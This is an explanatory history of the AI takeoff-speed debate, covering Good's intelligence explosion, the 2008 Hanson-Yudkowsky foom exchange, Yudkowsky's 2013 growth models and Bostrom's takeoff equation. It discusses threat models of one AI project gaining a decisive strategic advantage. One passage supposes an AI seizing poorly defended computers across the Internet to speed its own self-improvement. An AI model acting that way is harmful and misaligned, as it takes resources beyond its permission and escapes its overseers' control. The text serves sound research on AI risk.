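# The AI takeoff-speed dispute: from the 2008 foom debate to the 2021 MIRI conversations and the evidence since

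## What "takeoff" means and what was in dispute

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Since 2008, people who worry about the risks of AI have disagreed about how this period will go. One camp expects a single project to jump ahead of everyone else within days or months. The other expects many projects to advance together in steps that each have large effects, so weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive. Both positions grew out of a short argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers.

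### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations drop this condition, but the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

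Good had held the idea for some years. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he defined "explosive" as far faster than any previous progress in any science, and he expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that the machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. In the 1962 essay he also hoped that there would eventually be just one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

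The argument leaves the size of the effect open. A machine that can design a better machine might need ten years to design one that is one per cent better, and its successor might find the next one per cent harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this the central problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013): how much further improvement does an AI get by reinvesting its improvements in itself? MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, was earlier called the Singularity Institute, and its aim under that name was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

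Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction in a uranium pile, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For an AI, *k* would be the further gain in ability that each unit of gain yields when the system uses it to improve its own design. If *k* stays constant, an initial gain of one unit leads to a total gain of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. This total approaches 2 if *k* is one half, but grows without limit if *k* is above 1.

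Even then, the speed depends on how long each round takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if *k* had reached 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

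He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general speedup of the economy. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated him in 2008, had modelled an economy in which computers run software copies of human brains. Hanson concluded that world output might double in a matter of months, even though the model contains no mind smarter than an existing human.

### The basic terms

Later writers mostly replace Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" with *superintelligence*, which means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote several long forecasts of AI progress, one of which defined AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

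In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff as the time between these two levels. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that both levels are hard to define. She observes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to use the term for a less capable system, which leaves a larger gap between their AGI and superintelligence.

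*Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. This can happen to varying degrees. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, gives the example of Google improving its own search engine. If the improvement lets people find things 10% faster, and Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is tiny, and it becomes powerful only near what Bostrom called the crossover, the point after which the system itself does most of the work of improving it.

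A *decisive strategic advantage*, also Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. How large the lead must be depends on the competition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

### Four questions under one pair of labels

People who argued for a "fast" or a "slow" takeoff often meant different things by those terms. Barnett (2020) collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, after asking people to spell out their terms and finding that they meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Most of the disagreement is about four questions.

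Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last in calendar time. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Few others kept to his scale. Cotra, for example, describes a "slow" view on which the world becomes unrecognisable within years of the automation of science, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

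One question was whether AI progress would follow its earlier trend or jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies historical evidence bearing on the future of AI, measures a jump, or *discontinuity*, by how many years of past progress it packs into one advance. Barnett called a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress. He saw a difficulty with this definition, because technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. A forecast extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have been badly wrong, even though no single invention was responsible. Continuous progress can also be fast. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep to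 ski down safely.

In a *local* takeoff, one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world. In a *distributed* takeoff, many firms and laboratories advance together, trading with and copying one another. This was the main disagreement between Yudkowsky, who expected a local takeoff, and Hanson, who expected a distributed one. Barnett warns against reading Hanson as a believer in slow growth, since Hanson expected doubling times of months.

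The remaining question is how much the world will have changed before the strongest systems exist. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their builders intend), put this question at the centre of the dispute. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI, and that this version will already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. People who share his expectation are *gradualists*. On the *sudden-takeoff view*, AI crosses a threshold after which its power grows abruptly, and its earlier effects give little warning.

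A takeoff can be fast and continuous without one firm pulling ahead or the economy changing much. Suppose that AI ability, on some agreed measure, has doubled every month for five years, and that one January the best system matches a skilled professional. By the next January, after twelve more doublings, the best system is about 4,000 times as capable. This takeoff is continuous because progress followed the earlier trend, even though it took only a year. If three firms stay level throughout, it is also distributed. If regulators need two years to license each product, the economy looks much the same at the end of the year as at the start.

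If one of the firms leads the others by six months, the curve is as smooth as before, but the leader's system is always 64 times as capable as its rivals', which might be enough to dominate them. A long takeoff can also include a jump. A laboratory might gain ten years of progress in a weekend and then need thirty more years to reach superintelligence.

Actual forecasters hold mixed positions of this sort. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on Issa Rice's wiki, lists Yudkowsky as expecting little change in the world beforehand, then a discontinuity and one dominant project. It lists Christiano as expecting the opposite on all three points, although both men expect an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied for AI Impacts whether growth in world output had ever sped up abruptly, sides with Christiano in expecting a changed world and no discontinuity, but thinks a single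 project could still come to dominate. The table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, which mixes how abruptly AI advances with how many projects are in the lead.

### Takeoff speed and timelines

Timelines are forecasts of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast things change after that. People can easily confuse the two because "slow takeoff" sounds like a prediction that powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon (2024), in *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, blamed the confusion partly on the coincidence that Christiano, who popularised the phrase, expected takeoff to be both smooth and fairly late.

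Raemon thought that a smooth takeoff might well bring superintelligence sooner, because people would use each year's AI to help build the next year's, whereas in an abrupt takeoff that help would arrive only near the end. Raemon therefore preferred the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff.

A commenter on the same post gave a numerical example of a short takeoff with long timelines. In it, training the first *transformative AI* (AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution) takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations, and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴. The first figure is so large that the world might wait decades for transformative AI. Superintelligence could then follow within a year, since it needs only about three times as much computation.

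The reverse combination, short timelines with a slow takeoff, is common too. Cotra suspects that many people who are not especially worried about AI expect AGI within a few years but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs an argument for pursuing this combination deliberately, which it associates with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The argument is that a year during takeoff is more valuable for safety than a year before it, so reaching AGI earlier can make sense if the takeoff is then slower.

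### Why takeoff speed matters for safety

Alexander's account of the later debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), explains why the dispute matters in practice. In a gradual takeoff, people can see that a revolution is under way before the situation becomes desperate. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and there is time to involve governments. But nobody is in charge, and the result depends on ordinary political and economic competition. In a sudden takeoff, somebody may build transformative AI while conventional opinion still puts it thirty years away. The builders must have their alignment methods ready beforehand, without having tried them on anything comparable, but whoever gets there first can determine the outcome without lobbying anyone. Alexander concluded that the slower a takeoff one expects, the more one should work on steering governments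 and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

These consequences do not all depend on the same one of the four questions. Warning depends mostly on what weaker systems do in the world and whether anyone notices. The hypothetical one-year takeoff, though smooth, would give the public almost no warning because its products never got past the regulator. Testing on weaker systems needs continuity, since a method that works on one system is more likely to work on the next if the two are similar. It also needs enough time to run experiments and fix problems.

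Whether one builder could dominate depends on how far ahead it is and how much power that lead gives it. Cotra writes that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country that develops AGI first will probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Commenters on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed a project with a billion-dollar budget, which by one estimate would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this asked too much, since the project could seize armies or steal wealth instead. Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold gain would bring only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away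 with stealing theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capabilities could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a change.

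## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. They first argued there about the intelligence explosion in June, and returned to it in November and December in some fifty posts, with guest posts from the economist James Miller and from Carl Shulman, who also worked on the risks of AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and their comments. "Foom" is the informal word for a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself.

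On 18 November, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He attributed the gap to their methods, saying that he applied standard ideas from the study of economic growth, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own that few others had yet used.

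### Growth transitions and the outside view

Hanson argued from an *outside view*, which means forecasting an event from similar past events instead of analyzing its causes in detail. For comparison he used the few occasions when growth had abruptly sped up. Human output doubled about every 225,000 years in the foraging era, according to *Phase Shifts*, a blog post on one of Hanson's essays. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that it then doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Output therefore grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes a passage in which Hanson extended the list back to the growth of animal brains and of the universe.

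Hanson expected the next transition to be similar in size to earlier ones, to take a few years at most, and to leave the economy doubling every week to month. *Phase Shifts* reports that he expected the industrial doubling time to fall to about six years before the switch. A 60-fold speedup would then cut the doubling time to 37 days, and a 250-fold speedup would cut it to 9 days. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander later summarised Hanson's 2008 position as a gradual transition over decades or centuries. That fits Hanson's account of how inventions build on one another, but it leaves out how abruptly he expected growth to change.

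Three intervals are very little to extrapolate from. The statistician Olle Häggström, reviewing the book in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), found the data set too small and saw too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. Hanson himself did not rely heavily on the pattern. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it broke down, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

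Yudkowsky objected that the figures all come from a world in which human brains always ran at the same speed. Moore's law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips, depends on human engineers. He saw no reason for chips to keep improving at the old rate if those engineers thought a million times faster. He also found it odd to predict a one-month doubling time whether the next big invention was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his estimate covered whatever came next, and that he did not expect every invention to have the same effect.

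Hanson and Yudkowsky made no progress toward agreeing on a method. Yudkowsky distrusted comparisons that did not start from causes. Hanson answered that all reasoning about new things uses abstractions learned from old ones, and that thousands of researchers had tested the economists' abstractions over decades.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the November exchange with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which has identified a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, keep the main gains to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. If little would, he asked why the same plan should sound reasonable when the tool was an AI.

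Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, including that of the people building the computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was early to understand what became some of the most useful tools of the century, and it set out to use its tools to make better ones. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a demonstration of modern software would have saved the team. He argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

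### Optimization power and recursion

Yudkowsky measured a mind by its *optimization power*, its ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never form a vehicle of any kind, so designing a car takes a lot of optimization. Natural selection also optimizes, but it needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

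He then distinguished the process that does the optimizing from the things it produces. Cats did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and science has not changed the layout of the human brains that produced it. Occasionally a product does improve the process, as sexual reproduction did by letting selection recombine the genes of two parents. Yudkowsky thought that history moved faster after such events. An AI able to rewrite its own code would be different in kind, because it could change every part of the process that improved it. The only event he compared this to was the appearance of the first replicating molecule.

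Hanson tried to test the predictions of Yudkowsky's theory. If it was right, he reasoned, the largest accelerations should coincide with the beginnings of natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. The dramatic events in the fossil record matched this list poorly. Humans, farming and industry had brought accelerations of similar size, and Hanson thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much.

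Yudkowsky replied that population and output are poor measures of how fast designs improve. In his example, a new type of wolf hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy. It displaces the old type, and because the supply of prey has not grown, fewer wolves remain. The example is good, but it also makes his theory harder to check. Hanson told him that if the theory did not connect to the historical record, he hoped it connected to some other data. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted only rough, qualitative conclusions, and that these could rest on a looser fit.

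### The nuclear pile

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky's post of 24 November 2008, already contains the nuclear comparison he developed in his 2013 technical report. Enrico Fermi's team at Chicago stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and Fermi calculated that the multiplication factor *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The 57th layer was made of the same material as the others, but someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster, because raising *k* from 0.9994 to 1.0006 makes a harmless pile dangerous.

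If each improvement to an AI leads to *k* more of the same size, and *k* is below 1, one improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − *k*), including the first. The total is 10 if *k* is 0.9, 100 if *k* is 0.99, and about 1,700 if *k* is 0.9994. If *k* is above 1, the total grows without limit. A very small change in an AI near this threshold could therefore make an enormous difference to what follows, and the AI's earlier record would give little warning.

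All this assumes that *k* stays the same. Yudkowsky noted that neutrons can keep splitting identical atoms, but an AI cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code and has to invent something new each time. If the inventions get harder, *k* falls. Suppose *k* starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.3 each round. The successive gains are then 1, 1.5, 1.8, 1.62, 0.97 and 0.29, and the process stops at a total of about 7. The AI does not foom, even though it starts well above the threshold. Hanson expected something like this, with researchers taking the easy gains first and finding the rest very hard.

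One commenter complained that the Fermi story proved nothing Hanson would deny. Fermi had made a precise prediction from a tested model, the commenter wrote, and in this debate it was Hanson who claimed to have a tested model. Another replied that Hanson was only fitting a rough trend to a few historical events, which is far from Fermi's physics. Both complaints seem fair, since neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a measured value of *k* or an equivalent.

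The pile was an example of what Yudkowsky called a *cycle*, and he gave four other reasons to expect sudden jumps. In a *cascade*, one development leads to a different one. Farming, for instance, led to trade and debt records, which led to writing. An *insight*, such as calculus, makes many problems easier to solve. In *recursion*, the mind that makes the improvements rewrites itself. *Magic* was his term for advances that nobody can foresee, as people in the nineteenth century did not foresee nanotechnology.

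### What Engelbart's tools lacked

Yudkowsky used *k* to explain why Engelbart had not taken over the world. He compared the case to an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Run on its own code, the compiler might get 20% more done in the same time, which would let it find a few more savings. On generous assumptions, the gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. This is the same formula with *k* at 0.2, since 20% times 1/(1 − 0.2) is 25%.

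Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools were even weaker because most of the work of having ideas happens in parts of the brain that word processors don't improve. A tool that seems to make a writer 20% more productive may improve the creative part of the work by only 2%. A small company also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up the total by half a per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that UberTool would fail as a company of human engineers, but he did not extend this conclusion to an UberTool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

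Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that most office work did not count because it did not go into making better tools. Some readers raised a similar objection, that chip engineers already used computers to design computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested testing this by asking how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or speed up if they had sealed ones from 2018. He did not work at Intel and could not give the answer.

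Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had answered the Engelbart objection. If writing takes up 2% of research time, a better word processor can save at most 2% of that time. An AI's own thinking might make up 90%, but even if that thinking took no time, the other 10% would limit research to ten times its original speed. The AI might find ways to speed up the rest too, but Häggström asked why a defender of word processors could not give the same reply.

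### Eurisko, Cyc and the weight of content

Both men also drew on the work of Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who built a program called Eurisko in the 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and some of these created new heuristics or revised existing ones, including themselves. It began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But it stopped finding improvements, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules.

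Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko's changes to itself did not set off enough further changes because the program lacked insight and made them either blindly or by simple rules. Hanson pointed out that Lenat thought the program had known too little, and had therefore turned to Cyc, a project to enter a vast stock of common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, and wrote in *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December, that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon.

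A disagreement about architecture and content lay behind this. Architecture meant the general design with which a mind learns and reasons, and content meant the things it has learned. Yudkowsky thought that architecture separated humans from chimpanzees, and that a team that got it right could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson gave more weight to content. He thought that insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few that help everywhere and many that help only in one narrow area. He therefore expected that a team with a better architecture would still have to collect the narrow ones, and that no team could collect them all alone. Eurisko's failure does not settle the disagreement, since a program short of both architecture and content would also have stopped.

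### The "soft takeoff keyhole"

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI was unlikely to improve at a moderate speed. He compared it to investing in a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount each year (*y* = *mt*), while one who reinvests it gains in proportion to the total (d*y*/d*t* = *my*), so the total grows exponentially. Human research already grows roughly exponentially with brains that stay the same. If research also improved the brains, he argued, growth should either peter out or explode. Moderate growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he described as a narrow "keyhole".

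A reader pointed out that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. If *m* is 5% a year, *y* doubles every 14 years, and if *m* is 5% a day, it doubles every 14 days. Another asked how Yudkowsky could decline to predict the curve and yet rule out a takeoff of six months. He replied that one can judge how small a target is without knowing the exact path of the thing approaching it, and that the speeds people find natural are a small part of the possible range. Another comment was that people would do all the early work of improving the AI, and would build its parts for some time afterwards, so it would at least start out at a human pace.

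Yudkowsky drew his evidence against steeply diminishing returns from evolution. Roughly constant selection pressure kept improving hominid brains for about five million years, without each step taking exponentially longer than the last. This suggests that returns do not diminish steeply on the way up to human intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about what happens above that level.

He also described how an AI might cross the threshold without a clever idea. In his example, an AI runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make its planned changes. It takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on far more hardware. The extra hardware might raise *k* above 1, as extra uranium does in a pile.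 Yudkowsky expected the main break to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

### Whether rivals would share

A fast takeoff becomes a local one only if the leader's gains stay with the leader. According to Hanson, the leader's advantage shrinks when information leaks or when competitors share standards or depend on one another's products. It grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices or when each win makes the next one easier. He thought farmers and industrialists had gained much smaller leads than the first humans, mainly because other people could copy them.

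Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue set before human civilisation, in which a sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with hominids, so they will be 95% as good at trading ideas and will share in whatever the hominids achieve. Hanson accepted the history but explained it differently. He argued that chimpanzees could not copy a better brain because useful genes do not pass between species, whereas people constantly copy one another's ideas. Yudkowsky replied that people could not copy an AI's improvements either, since nobody can install a better cortical algorithm in a human head. This is a strong reply about humans, but it does not explain why other AIs could not use the improvement. Hanson told Yudkowsky that this was the key point he had been waiting for him to argue.

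### Brain emulations and the guest posts

Hanson thought the first machine intelligence would probably be a *whole brain emulation*, a software copy of a particular person's brain. He guessed this would take two to six decades, and accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades away. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper, mostly through many small savings, and would find the revenue from selling them hard to resist. Emulations would soon do most of the work in a much faster economy.

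Yudkowsky saw emulations as people running on computers, and thought a world full of them would be like the present one, but faster. But he doubted that the scenario would stay as Hanson described it, because he thought anyone who understood emulations well enough to make them a thousand times more efficient could also make them smarter.

Shulman argued that even emulations could lead to a local takeoff. Once running a copy of an engineer costs less than hiring one, a project can add researchers by adding hardware. In his model, *s* is the research done so far, *h* is the hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run, so *s* grows at the rate *h* × *e*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research doubles at regular intervals, and with ten times the hardware, each doubling takes a tenth of the time. A government could supply that hardware by taking over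 server farms.

Hanson replied that a firm gets no free advantage from using its own emulations, because it gives up the rent that others would have paid for them. Shulman answered that renting them out would risk leaking the design, which was worth far more while nobody else had it. Miller noted that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman's case therefore depends on secrecy, or on a state willing to seize the technology.

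Miller suggested in his own post that a group with $300 million could rent idle computers worth about $3 billion for a thousand hours and run one slow, extremely expensive emulation. Everybody would then know that cheap emulations were coming, and he feared that the United States and China would each take large risks to develop them first. Hanson objected that Miller and Shulman both assumed a total war, and that people who thought war unlikely would trade.

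### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's reference page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book of the same title includes a transcript.

By then each had a position that events could in principle count against. Yudkowsky held that a sufficiently capable AI would produce most of its own progress, so one project could outpace everyone else's combined research. He gave no growth rate and did not claim to know the path. He considered a primitive AI improving itself to be a major route, but only one of several possible ones. Hanson held that any one team would keep getting most of its progress from outside the team. He expected an economy of many projects and many kinds of emulation, each trained for particular work, in which the leaders would grow very rich and their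 rivals would stay close behind.

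## Growth models and the argument over AlphaGo, 2013 to 2017

After his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky still had no equation for the process he was predicting. Anders Sandberg, who surveyed models of technological speedup in 2010, had found almost none that described an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to start filling that gap, and presented it as a "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate. He proposed that each side write down a curve relating the work an AI puts into improving itself to the improvement it gets back, then say which curves history had already ruled out.

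### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, run faster or improve its own design. Yudkowsky called the gains from this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and described three possibilities in terms of *k*, the multiplication factor from his nuclear-pile comparison.

If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles. For example, suppose the gain from work *w* is the natural logarithm of *w*. A thousand units then yield a gain of 6.908, and adding that gain to the original work raises the yield only to 6.915. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI grows exponentially, much as the world economy does, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and each round is short, the AI improves explosively, because it can rewrite its software or rent more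 servers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The historical evidence was mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate, which looks like a fizzle. But better software had also raised their ratings. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second.

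Chip-making looked more favorable to Yudkowsky's case, because the power of Intel's chips had grown faster than its research spending, which had itself grown exponentially. Science looked less favorable, because the number of published papers doubled about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that social factors diluted the average researcher's contribution as fast as new researchers joined. He also mentioned a less cynical explanation, that later discoveries are harder. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for takeoff, since a well-designed population of AIs might avoid the failings of human institutions but would still face the harder problems.

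Yudkowsky's most original evidence came from the growth of hominid brains. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection should favor a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concluded that better brain design must have made more brain tissue worth having, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. For an AI, this would mean that better algorithms increase the benefit of buying more hardware.

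The inference is sound, but it doesn't give a growth rate. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, and a small advantage in intelligence may have brought a large advantage in finding mates. Yudkowsky accepted that this would make the evidence weaker for a machine working on a technical problem, because the machine gets no extra benefit from being slightly smarter than its rivals.

Yudkowsky also asked what would happen to Moore's law if the chip designers ran on chips. If human designers double computing speed in 18 months, designers running twice as fast should need 9 months for the next doubling, then 4.5 months, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point the formula predicts infinite speed. Yudkowsky did not believe that prediction, because chips would reach physical limits and some work has to wait for the outside world, but he thought the calculation pointed in the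 right direction.

Yudkowsky defended this kind of reasoning with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, governments learned that the old trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted when policy changed, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Lucas concluded that a forecast should rest on the causes behind a trend when those causes are about to change. Yudkowsky thought Moore's law was such a trend. But nobody had measured the causes he wanted to use, and he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

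### When a lead would grow

The 2013 report also explained the disagreement over local and distributed takeoff more clearly. Yudkowsky pointed out that even if knowledge makes it easier to get more knowledge, the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, largely because China could import what others had already discovered.

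The same goes for AI projects, as Hanson had argued in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff if there were few leading projects, if they kept their results secret, and if their systems were too different to exchange code. A late burst of progress would also make a local takeoff more likely, because it could turn a seven-day lead into a huge technological advantage. In the opposite case, many similar AIs would trade improvements, and a project would earn more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. Nobody could solve 90% of a major problem before somebody else had solved 88% of it.

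He still leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected very large returns. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, he argued, no rival would make the same discovery in that time. He did not find that speed plausible, but the example shows why the length of the takeoff has to be compared with the gap between the leading projects. Computer chess had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view, because programs had improved faster once their authors began to publish the code. He no longer thought a distributed takeoff "completely unthinkable".

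### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reduced the question to two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power means the amount of skilled design effort going into a system, from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom presented the equation as qualitative, since he had no units for any of its terms.

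Its predictions depend on how the two quantities change as the system improves. In one example, ability, *I*, starts at 1 and at first rises at a rate of 1 per year.

If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, ability grows linearly, by 1 every year (d*I*/d*t* = 1), as it would for a fixed team working on a problem that gets neither easier nor harder.

If a system's work on its own improvement is proportional to its ability and recalcitrance stays constant, its ability grows exponentially (d*I*/d*t* = *I*), doubling about every eight months.

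If recalcitrance also falls as ability rises, so that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve, the rate becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*², which gives *I* = 1/(1 − *t*). Ability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of the year.

| Time | Constant effort and recalcitrance | Effort rises with ability | Effort rises and recalcitrance falls |
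|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 years | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 years | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

*Takeoff Speed*, a blog post, works through the last case with a toy model. An AI starts work on 1 January, makes its first breakthrough around 10 January, and gets about 10% faster with each breakthrough. By 20 March it is making one a day, and late on 29 March it is making one every second. Each speedup is small, but the waiting times add up to only about three months. The model assumes that every breakthrough takes the same amount of thinking, so it leaves out the possibility that later ones are harder.

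*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) bases its objection on that tendency. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it cancels the growth in effort, and progress becomes roughly linear again. Bostrom discusses easy improvements running out, so Benthall was wrong to write that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. But Benthall was right that the explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes.

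Benthall also tried to show that an AI would have difficulty improving itself. An AI can get better at prediction by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. Its calculations cannot be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, so eventually it needs new hardware and data from outside. This shows that improvement through software alone must end somewhere, but the limit could be far above human level.

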